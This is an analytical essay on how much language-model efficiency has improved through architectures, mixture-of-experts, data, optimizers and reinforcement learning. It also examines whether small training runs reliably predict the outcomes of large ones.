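For the scaling runs, the team trained modern and old-style transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained each model on 40 tokens of web text per parameter. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or eight minutes on an H100. The team chose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, by trying eight values in short runs at each of 11 sizes.

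They then fitted a curve to the best results of each family from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward:

loss = 1.9 + A·C⁻ᵅ

The 1.9 is their estimate of the floor, E.

| Model family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Old-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor (5.3 in total), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above the floor. Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77x, more than the Chicago group's 20–50x. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

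The 2017 transformer and the modern one have almost the same exponent, so the changes made since 2017 help about equally at every scale the team tested. Switching the optimizer from SGD to AdamW also barely changed the exponent.

The low end of the compute range matters most for the question of discovery. The modern transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, while the LSTM needed about 8 × 10¹⁵. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 2.5 seconds to do the transformer's computation and 20 seconds to do the LSTM's. If the fitted curves held far below the measured range, the two architectures would reach the same loss at around 10¹³ FLOP.

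Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent advances may look modest in small experiments, which would make them hard to identify early. They add that some algorithms might hurt performance at small scale and improve it at large scale. Their experiments contain no example of either. The one architecture with a clearly steeper slope was already far ahead in the smallest comparison they report.

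Speech recordings gave a different result. In Droppo and Elibol's tests, small LSTMs did better than small transformers. The exponents from these tests imply that a tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute raises the transformer's relative efficiency by a factor of only about 1.4.

The LSTMs may explain part of the difference. Droppo and Elibol used layer normalization throughout and added shortcut connections around every layer but the first, whereas Gundlach's team used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. The task may matter too. Droppo and Elibol's speech recordings had 100 time steps per second, so the last few steps contain much of what a model needs to predict the next one, which suits an LSTM's limited memory. A group that first tried small transformers on speech would have had to notice how quickly they improved with scale to see their promise. The Google team tried the transformer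 on text, where its lead appears almost at once.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

The MIT team designed its experiments to explain an earlier estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 22,000x by 2023. (Halving every eight months for 11 full years would give about 93,000x, so the total depends heavily on the exact rate and dates.)

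Ho and colleagues ran few experiments of their own. They collected 231 models with known sizes, amounts of training data and scores on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Then they fitted a scaling law in which the parameters and data of later models count for more:

effective parameters = N·eᵃᵗ

effective data = D·eᵇᵗ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, t is the publication date in years after a reference date, and a and b are the rates of progress. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula and preferred one that uses the same scaling exponents for every architecture and year. Versions with changing exponents fitted the data almost as well.

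The preferred version assumes that a year of progress saves the same share of compute at every scale. It therefore counts any extra benefit that transformers get from larger runs as progress over time.

Gundlach and colleagues replaced the steady trend with specific advances. They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which their trend line gives as the compute of notable models in 2023, and split the total gain into three factors:

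352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Replacing the LSTM with an old-style transformer gives the factor of 352, and moving to Chinchilla scaling gives the 3.7. The remaining 2.6 is close to the product of the measured 1.33x for the changes since 2017 and an assumed 2x for MoE. The unrounded factors multiply to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain and Chinchilla scaling for 16%.

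This leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The team suggests it could come from better training data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in its own exponents.

The 22,000x estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that developers who use more compute also tend to have better algorithms, and a trend based only on dates cannot separate the two effects. According to Epoch AI, this could mean that the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower. If so, the small gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is weak support for the new account, because the 22,000 figure is so uncertain.

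### Progress compared with what?

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer increases compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, the gain from MoE transformers over LSTMs grows 63% a year without any new ideas. After five years, that gain would be more than 11 times its starting size, while the gain over ordinary transformers would still be 2x.

Only the comparison with ordinary transformers is useful to a developer who already has them. Frontier developers no longer train LSTMs, so the transformer's growing compute savings over a hypothetical LSTM don't give them a better model than they would get just by scaling up the transformer.

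Holding compute fixed removes this effect. Forethought compared a gain of 155x with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP to a gain of 21,400x under the actual growth in compute. Those figures use an earlier version of the MIT team's results, in which the transformer's gain at 2017 compute was 91x rather than 77x.

If MoE is worth 2x, then MoE and the other changes since 2017 account for only about 2.7x of the 155x gain, which leaves nearly 60x for the transformer. Without the transformer, efficiency at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have doubled only once every five or six years.

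In the latest version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for still smaller runs, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20x in a decade. Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, gives 32x over the same period, so hardware would have improved faster than algorithms at that scale.

### How far to trust the curves

The growth from 7.9x to 29x is much better supported than the 352x, though even the 29x involves a short extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, and on the fitted curve an LSTM needs several times that much compute to reach a loss of 2.5 above the floor.

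The estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, pointed out in his analysis for Epoch AI that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The extrapolation is even larger for the LSTM. If the modern transformer uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, which is at least a hundred million times the compute used in the largest LSTM run.

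Over such distances, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by ±25% while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The earlier figure of 6,930x is well inside this range, so the revision is unsurprising. Across the whole range, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling still account for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

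Another team's results support the transformer's curve. Splitting text into tokens the same way, that team found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, close to the 0.093 here. There is much less evidence for the LSTM's curve, because few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. The MIT team acknowledges that more careful tuning might narrow the gap between the two. Researchers took years to work out how to scale transformers, and they never gave LSTMs as much study.

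The team did check some of its choices. It removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, after finding that it raised one LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. It also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than single-layer ones.

But other choices may have held the LSTM back as it grew. The team enlarged it only by widening its single layer, which has about 1.2 million parameters in the largest LSTM. The table that represents the 50,257 possible tokens has 19.3 million. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters are in the layers that process the text. The team also let the training signal travel back through only 32 tokens in the LSTM, a setting taken from an earlier study of well-tuned LSTMs, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of each text.

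A better LSTM might therefore have a steeper curve. But 128 tokens is very short, and longer texts would probably favor the transformer, which can draw directly on any earlier token. These errors work in opposite directions but are unlikely to cancel exactly, so the true figure is probably in the hundreds but could be much lower or higher than 352x.

Other studies conflict on whether architecture changes the slope at all. Several have found similar exponents across architectures, and in much of the theory the exponent depends mainly on the data. Droppo and Elibol found a difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers in another field, with other data and a stronger LSTM, which makes such a difference more credible.

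### Is mixture-of-experts worth 2x or 20x?

The MIT team did not test MoE, which is hard to train well in very small models. Its 2x figure comes from a few earlier comparisons, most of which found a gain of about 2x or less. Two studies of how MoE scales found much larger gains.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to more of them, keeping the compute per token about the same. They trained more than 100 models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters. They estimated that a well-designed mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an ordinary transformer trained with 20 times the compute, and that the gain exceeds 40x beyond 10²⁵ FLOP.

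An ordinary transformer would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to match an MoE trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, a 20x difference. The team's largest MoE runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated at six FLOP per active parameter per training token. Even the 20x figure therefore relies on extrapolating the fitted curves, and the 40x figure relies on extrapolating them by five orders of magnitude.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group reported a lower figure, based on more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They tuned the training settings separately for each level of compute. They found that the gain depends mainly on the share of experts that process each token, and predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10²² FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active.

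They then tested the prediction by training an MoE model, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and an ordinary transformer with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the MoE model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, while the ordinary transformer averaged 44.0. The ordinary transformer used about seven times as much compute, so the prediction held. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute because both models were actually trained. However, the comparison covers only one scale, so it doesn't show how fast the gain grows.

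Tian and colleagues attribute their lower estimate partly to tuning. Krajewski's team used the same settings throughout, which may have put some models at a disadvantage. They also activated a smaller share of the experts, which tends to increase the gain. For the design that reaches 7x at 10²² FLOP, the Ant Group formula gives between 4x and 5x at 10²⁰ FLOP, where Krajewski's team estimated 20x. The 4x to 5x figure assumes that the formula uses a base-10 logarithm of compute, which reproduces the published prediction.

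The two studies agree more closely on how fast MoE's gain grows with compute. The 20x and 40x figures imply that it rises by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the Ant Group formula implies about 25%. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by about 90%. So MoE's gain probably does depend on scale, but much less than the transformer's, and the flat 2x figure is wrong mainly because it is too low for modern designs.

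In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues found that the advantage of MoE shrinks as models grow, and predicted that ordinary models would eventually perform better. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski's team and Tian's team both attribute the result to this fixed amount of data. MoE models need longer training to perform their best, so the largest ones fell behind because they were trained on too little text.

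In theory, the gain from adding experts could also stay about the same at every scale. This would happen where doing so mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyzes when that is the case.

If MoE had been worth 7x instead of 2x in 2023, the MIT team's total would have been nearly 12,000x instead of 3,360x, within a factor of two of the 22,000x. But the most efficient MoE designs came later, so they can't explain much of the progress up to 2023.

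Tian and colleagues found that using a smaller share of an MoE model's experts lowered the loss at every level of compute they tested, starting at 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 40 minutes on an H100. An automated search could therefore also detect this gain in small experiments, but it might miss the gain if it stopped training too early, because MoE models can do worse than ordinary transformers in short runs.

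### Better data as the main driver

Some researchers think that better data is the largest source of progress and that the debate about architectures misses it. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect, apart from RLVR and an extra stage of training on selected data after most of pretraining. Both also depend on good data. Millidge considered most other changes, including smaller experts, minor compared with better data.

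*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a direct test. They took seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on much more of the web and kept only text that a classifier judged likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained small transformers with every combination of recipe and collection, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

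At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency by 12.0x over the oldest, and the newest recipe improved it by 3.7x. Together they improved it by about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year), rather than the 44x that multiplying the two gains would give. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent effects on a score don't necessarily produce compute savings that multiply.

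The researchers give reasons not to apply the result directly to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they gain more from careful data selection, while large models can learn from mediocre text and may run short of data if developers filter too much. Many newer recipes also mainly keep very large runs stable, a benefit that doesn't appear at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer was introduced, and includes no MoE models.

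Gundlach and colleagues cite some evidence from larger runs, a 2024 comparison of training sets that used between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. The reported gain from the study's own new dataset was 10x, while most older web datasets were within about 3x of one another.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different measures. Ho's team and Gundlach's team both measured how well models predict ordinary text. Training on textbooks and solved problems may barely improve those predictions, or even worsen them, while greatly improving a model's answers to exam questions. Better data is therefore a strong explanation for rising benchmark scores but a weak one for the 22,000x gain.

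In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes combines the two. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, amount to perhaps 10x. As a check he uses nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests one way to divide this up:

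6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (data) = 600

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. But the total is real, and it suggests that software made a GPT-2-level model roughly 100 times cheaper to train without a new basic architecture.

The table compares the estimates. The last two rows leave out the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

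| Source | Period | Compute | Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Growing | Prediction of text | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Growing | Prediction of text | 2.1x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | Prediction of text | About 1.3x |
| Forethought | 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Prediction of text | 1.9x |
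| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | About 10¹⁹ FLOP | Easy benchmarks | 1.6x |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2019–2026 | Enough to match GPT-2 | Cost, without cheaper hardware | 1.9x |

When improvements in data are counted, progress at small scale looks much faster than the doubling every five or six years that architecture and training methods alone would give. Researchers can also make much of this progress with small experiments. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different data and comparing the results.

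Some data gains do require training a large model first. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation can reproduce existing abilities with much less compute, but Ho notes that it doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the best model already trained.

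Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter, but that neither fully explains the speed of progress. He points out that models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale.

### Reinforcement learning

These estimates mostly leave out probably the largest recent change, the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models did as well on difficult science and mathematics questions as if they had been trained with about ten times as much compute. The models also used much more compute to answer each question, which offsets part of that gain.

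That estimate gives the gain for one generation of models, but not how the gain changes with scale. Forethought reports that, in several studies, small models trained with RLVR stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones. This suggests that the method benefits from scale. But the difference could also arise only because small models start at a lower level, since a model that starts out worse would probably end up worse after the same training.

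To separate the two, researchers would need to apply the same reinforcement learning to a family of models that differ only in pretraining compute. They could then estimate how much more pretraining compute each model would need to achieve the same improvement without it. If every model needed ten times as much, RLVR would be a scale-independent gain, even though the models with more pretraining would still perform better.

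## Whether small runs predict large ones

A company can't try every promising idea in its largest training run, so it has to judge most of them from smaller runs. This can work well for a single method. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It is harder to forecast which of two methods will do better at large scale, because the answer can depend on a small difference in how fast their losses fall as compute grows, and careless tuning can hide that difference or create a false one.

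### How researchers extrapolate

Researchers compare an old method with a new one by training both at several levels of compute, such as 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each level, they tune model size, learning rate and other settings separately for each method. They then fit a scaling law to each method's best losses and compare the two curves at the compute of the planned large run. If they have enough compute, they leave one larger run out of the fit and use it to check the forecast.

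Here is an invented example in which the better method looks worse at first. The loss above the floor is

old method: 2.0·(C/10¹⁷)^(−0.050)

new method: 2.1·(C/10¹⁷)^(−0.060)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.000 | 2.100 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.783 | 1.829 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.589 | 1.593 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.416 | 1.387 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.796 | 0.695 |

The new method loses in all three of the smallest runs, but its deficit shrinks from 5% to 0.3%. The curves cross at

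C = 10¹⁷ × (2.1/2.0)^(1/0.010) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

and at 10²⁵ FLOP the old method would need 15 times as much compute to match the new one.

The weak point is the gap between the two exponents, 0.010. The formula divides by this gap, so a small error in it moves the crossing point a long way. The next table changes only the new method's exponent.

| True gap | Curves cross at (FLOP) | Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP |
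|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 2.4x |
| 0.010 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 15x |
| 0.015 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 95x |

If the gap were 0.005 instead of 0.010, the new method's loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP would be 1.630 instead of 1.593, a difference of 0.037. Poor tuning can easily cause an error of that size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) cut one small model's loss from 3.298 to 3.263 just by doubling the warm-up (the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters). A researcher who missed an improvement like that in the new method's largest run would forecast a gain of about 2.4x when the true gain was 15x.

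Testing over a wider range of compute reduces this problem. If the runs cover four factors of ten instead of two, the same percentage error in the last loss changes the estimated gap by half as much. The small runs need only show that the gap is above zero, not exactly where the curves cross, because the new method is ahead at 10²⁵ FLOP in every row of the second table. A gap above zero would justify a test at 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes about three days per run on one H100.

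The exponent also depends on whether the fit includes a floor. According to a survey of scaling laws in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05, but the exponent for the loss above the floor can be about 0.154. Researchers can therefore compare two methods' exponents only if both fits treat the floor in the same way. A curve without a floor also falls toward zero, so the loss it predicts eventually becomes too low.

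### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI fitted a scaling law that included a floor on loss to smaller models trained in the same way, and used it to forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. None of the smaller models used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest took at most about 2 × 10²¹, or two months on one H100. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the final run began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

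People often quote the ratio as 1/1,000, but that figure belongs to a second forecast, of how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems,

−log(pass rate) ≈ α·C⁻ᵏ

where α and k are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

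Both forecasts concern a single method, so they show that OpenAI could predict how well a larger version of that method would perform, but not whether a different method would beat it. OpenAI had also put a lot of work into making its methods predictable, because it could not do much tuning at full size. A new idea from an automated researcher may not scale so smoothly. However, a company could require new methods to scale predictably before adopting them, and would lose only the advances that fail this test.

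OpenAI used large runs as well as small ones to prepare for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, quotes the company's staff as saying they had "a number of very large de-risking runs". One of them also called predictable loss a defining feature of the GPT models. But in the note-writer's opinion, GPT-4.5 was not good enough to justify the high cost of running it. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have shown whether the model was worth building.

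### Why the 2020 scaling law was wrong

Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling rule shows how an error in an exponent has a larger effect when a rule is extrapolated to larger runs. Under their rule, the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research put the exponent at about 0.5. With 10,000 times as much compute, the best model would be about 830 times larger and trained on 12 times as much text under the 2020 rule, while both would increase by a factor of 100 under the 2022 rule.

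Developers had followed the older rule. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. The newer rule recommends about 20. DeepMind tested its newer rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about the same compute.

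In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to several mistakes in the small runs. Kaplan's team had left out the compute for the final layer, which scores every possible next token. In a model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that layer has about 26 million parameters, and the rest of the network has about 25 million. Leaving it out therefore misses about half the compute, compared with less than half a percent in a model the size of GPT-3. Because the missing share shrinks as models grow, the omission changed the slope of the fit.

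The warm-up caused another error. Kaplan's team used the same number of warm-up steps for every model, so warm-up took up much of a short run. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, and made the best model size appear to rise too quickly as compute grew. Porian's team found that the optimizer's settings also needed adjusting for each model size. The way the learning rate fell during training, which DeepMind had blamed, made little difference in the 2024 experiments.

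With these corrections, Porian's team got a rule close to DeepMind's from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Small runs were therefore enough to find the right rule, but in 2020 nobody knew which details mattered.

### Muon's shrinking advantage

The optimizer Muon is a newer test of whether a method found on small models works on large ones. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 while working on the nanoGPT speedruns, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. A run takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP.

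Most developers had been using AdamW, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient (the direction and strength of the change that would lower the loss) and divides it by the gradient's typical size. Muon instead treats all the parameters in a matrix together. If M is the matrix of averaged gradients, it can be factored as

M = PΣQᵀ

where P and Qᵀ contain the directions of the update and Σ contains their strengths. Muon drops Σ and uses PQᵀ, so every direction gets the same strength and a few strong ones can't dominate. In practice, it approximates PQᵀ with a handful of matrix multiplications, which add less than 10% to the time of each step if the developer implements them well.

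Developers of large Chinese models soon adopted Muon. *MuonAll* (2025) describes Moonlight, an MoE model that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, that run took about 10²³ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much as a speedrun. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models trained with Muon, and says that Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in loss.

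These models show that Muon works at large scale, but not how much it helps, since developers rarely train such a model again with AdamW. The guide puts the gain at about 2x over AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that many claims of this size came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. In one widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, correcting AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast.

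The researchers tuned each optimizer separately and trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's losses and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. No optimizer had a speedup over AdamW of more than about 1.4x. Speedups were largest for the smallest models, and Muon's fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers then fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and forecast that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

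For a model of fixed size, though, Muon's speedup grew with more training text. Extra training compute can go toward more parameters, more text or both, and these had opposite effects on the speedup, so it is incomplete to say that Muon's gain "shrinks with scale". At high ratios of text to parameters, another optimizer, Soap, overtook Muon, so the ranking of the new methods also depended on how the researchers scaled up.

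Later experiments cast doubt on the forecast for larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a model that uses 8 billion of its 72 billion parameters per token and was trained on a trillion tokens. Training took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly eight times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run in the forecast. Muon reached a lower loss and better benchmark scores than AdamW, with a batch twice as large. The larger experiment also used a different architecture and much more text per parameter, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer who had dropped Muon because of the forecast would have made a mistake.

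Batch size may explain part of this. Large batches let more chips work in parallel, and AdamW gains less from them than Muon does. Batch size also seems to explain why another group ranked the optimizers differently in 2025, with two variants of AdamW ahead of Muon. That group's most thoroughly tuned tests used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The group seems to have worked mostly with one to eight H100s, where small batches can be more practical, and Wen's team had the equivalent of about 12.

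So a shortage of chips can lead researchers to the wrong ranking even when they have enough FLOP. If they suspect that batch size matters, they can avoid this by processing a large batch in pieces and updating the parameters only after the last piece. This takes longer on a few chips than on a large cluster but gives nearly the same result.

### Repairing a gain that shrinks

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, found a way to keep Muon's advantage from shrinking, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters. Their method, Hyperball, changes how training controls the size of the numbers in a weight matrix.

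In a modern transformer, multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant often has little effect on the output, because a later step rescales the numbers anyway. What matters is the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions among its entries. Standard training adds an update at each step and also shrinks the weights slightly, which is called weight decay. How far the direction turns depends on how large the update is compared with the weights, so the developer controls it only indirectly. Hyperball fixes the size of both:

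new W = R·normalize(W − ηR·normalize(u))

Here W is the weight matrix, u is the optimizer's update, R is the fixed size of the weights and η is the learning rate. "Normalize" means rescaling a matrix to size 1. The learning rate now directly sets how far the weights rotate.

Hyperball makes it easier to carry settings from small models to large ones. In tests on models of different depths and widths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 2 to 4 for the standard versions of AdamW and Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup over AdamW was 1.2x to 1.3x with Hyperball and about 1.1x without it. The speedup grew with longer training.

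The researchers also compared Muon with Hyperball against AdamW by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The loss was 0.04 lower with Muon and Hyperball. They chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this is weaker evidence than the smaller tests.

Some of Muon's decline was therefore avoidable, and the researchers found both the decline and a remedy in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. This favors Greenblatt's view that careful small experiments can be enough. But the largest run in the 2025 comparison, which trained a model of that size on 193 billion tokens, took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 40 days on one H100. The researchers would have seen only a healthy speedup if they had stopped at 130 million parameters.

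Hyperball also shows the risk of stopping runs early. It starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and moves ahead only as the learning rate falls near the end. In the 2025 tests, too, the ranking of optimizers sometimes changed during this last phase. A search that stopped weak runs halfway would sometimes discard the optimizer that would have finished best. Training a smaller model to the end is a safer way to save compute.

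### Filters that stop helping

Data filters can also lose their advantage. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether removing low-quality web pages still helps when compute is plentiful. They started with a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Training on all of it was far beyond their budget, so they applied five common filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample.

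This design let the researchers imitate a very large training run with little compute. A developer with enough compute will eventually run short of good text and have to repeat it. By shrinking the collection of text, the researchers could reach that point with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied how long they trained each model, often repeating the same text many times.

At low compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results. With the smallest model, even after 100 billion tokens of training, it seemed unlikely ever to overtake the text from four of the five filters. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. The researchers think useful and useless text interfere with each other in a small model, while a large one can keep them apart internally. Even adding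 documents with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model.

To estimate when this would happen for the whole collection, the team compared unfiltered text with text filtered by one method, RefinedWeb, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text gave better results after about one pass through the smallest sample and about ten passes through the largest. Two ways of extrapolating the trend both put the crossing point for all 240 trillion tokens near 10³⁰ FLOP.

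The forecast crossing point is at about a thousand times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, so the filter should still help in today's largest runs. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, training runs will reach that point in a little over four years. The date is very uncertain. At the crossing point for the largest sample, the billion-parameter model's run took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the forecast extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond that. Synthetic text could also move the crossing point, and the researchers did not test mixture-of-experts models.

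A company whose largest possible run is 10²⁷ FLOP can ignore a filter's failure at 10³⁰ FLOP. It only needs to know whether the crossing point is above or below the size of its runs.

### False positives

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino as saying that many ideas look good only at small scale, which suggests that cases like these are common inside OpenAI. He gives no numbers in the quote, so we don't know how many ideas fail, how small the first tests are or how much compute it takes to expose the failures. Some ideas may fail because their gains shrink at larger scale, and others because they were first compared with a badly tuned baseline.

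Chance is a third, and it would matter more with a large automated workforce. Suppose researchers test a thousand useless ideas, and random variation typically shifts the measured improvement in loss by 0.003. The luckiest idea will then appear to lower the loss by about 0.01. On the old method's curve in the example above, that looks like a 13% saving in compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP. A company that moved the best-looking ideas straight to large runs would waste many of those runs.

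Repeating a small run with different random starting values takes little compute and removes false positives caused by chance. Fixing a badly tuned baseline takes more work, but not necessarily larger runs. Only the ideas that pass both checks need tests at several scales, and researchers can spot some of the gains that shrink as runs get larger from the trend in those tests. They could therefore need far fewer large runs than Paino's remark might suggest. But his experience is with one of the best-equipped companies in the field, which presumably did many of these checks already.

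### Which advances extrapolate well

Savings in memory and arithmetic are the easiest to forecast because researchers can often calculate them before anyone builds the model, as with MQA. Researchers still need experiments to check that quality doesn't fall.

Changes that lower the loss smoothly are the next easiest to predict, provided that researchers tune both methods and test them over a wide range. For example, a full training run confirmed the Ant Group team's forecast of a roughly sevenfold gain from MoE. Training settings can follow smooth trends too. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas for the best settings using models with up to 520 million parameters, then used them to choose AdamW's settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best they could find by searching directly.

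Abilities that small models lack are much harder to forecast. Sometimes a small model only seems to lack an ability because it rarely succeeds, and a more sensitive measure will reveal it. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, and OpenAI's formula for HumanEval holds with k set to 0.15 for illustration. The success rate would rise to about 0.8% with ten times the compute and about 18% with 10,000 times. Researchers could measure this trend by giving the small model 100,000 tries, whereas one try per problem would show almost no successes.

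This method fails if the small model never succeeds. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough tries, because it couldn't reliably estimate very low success rates. Some trends also reverse, so extending them gives the wrong prediction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

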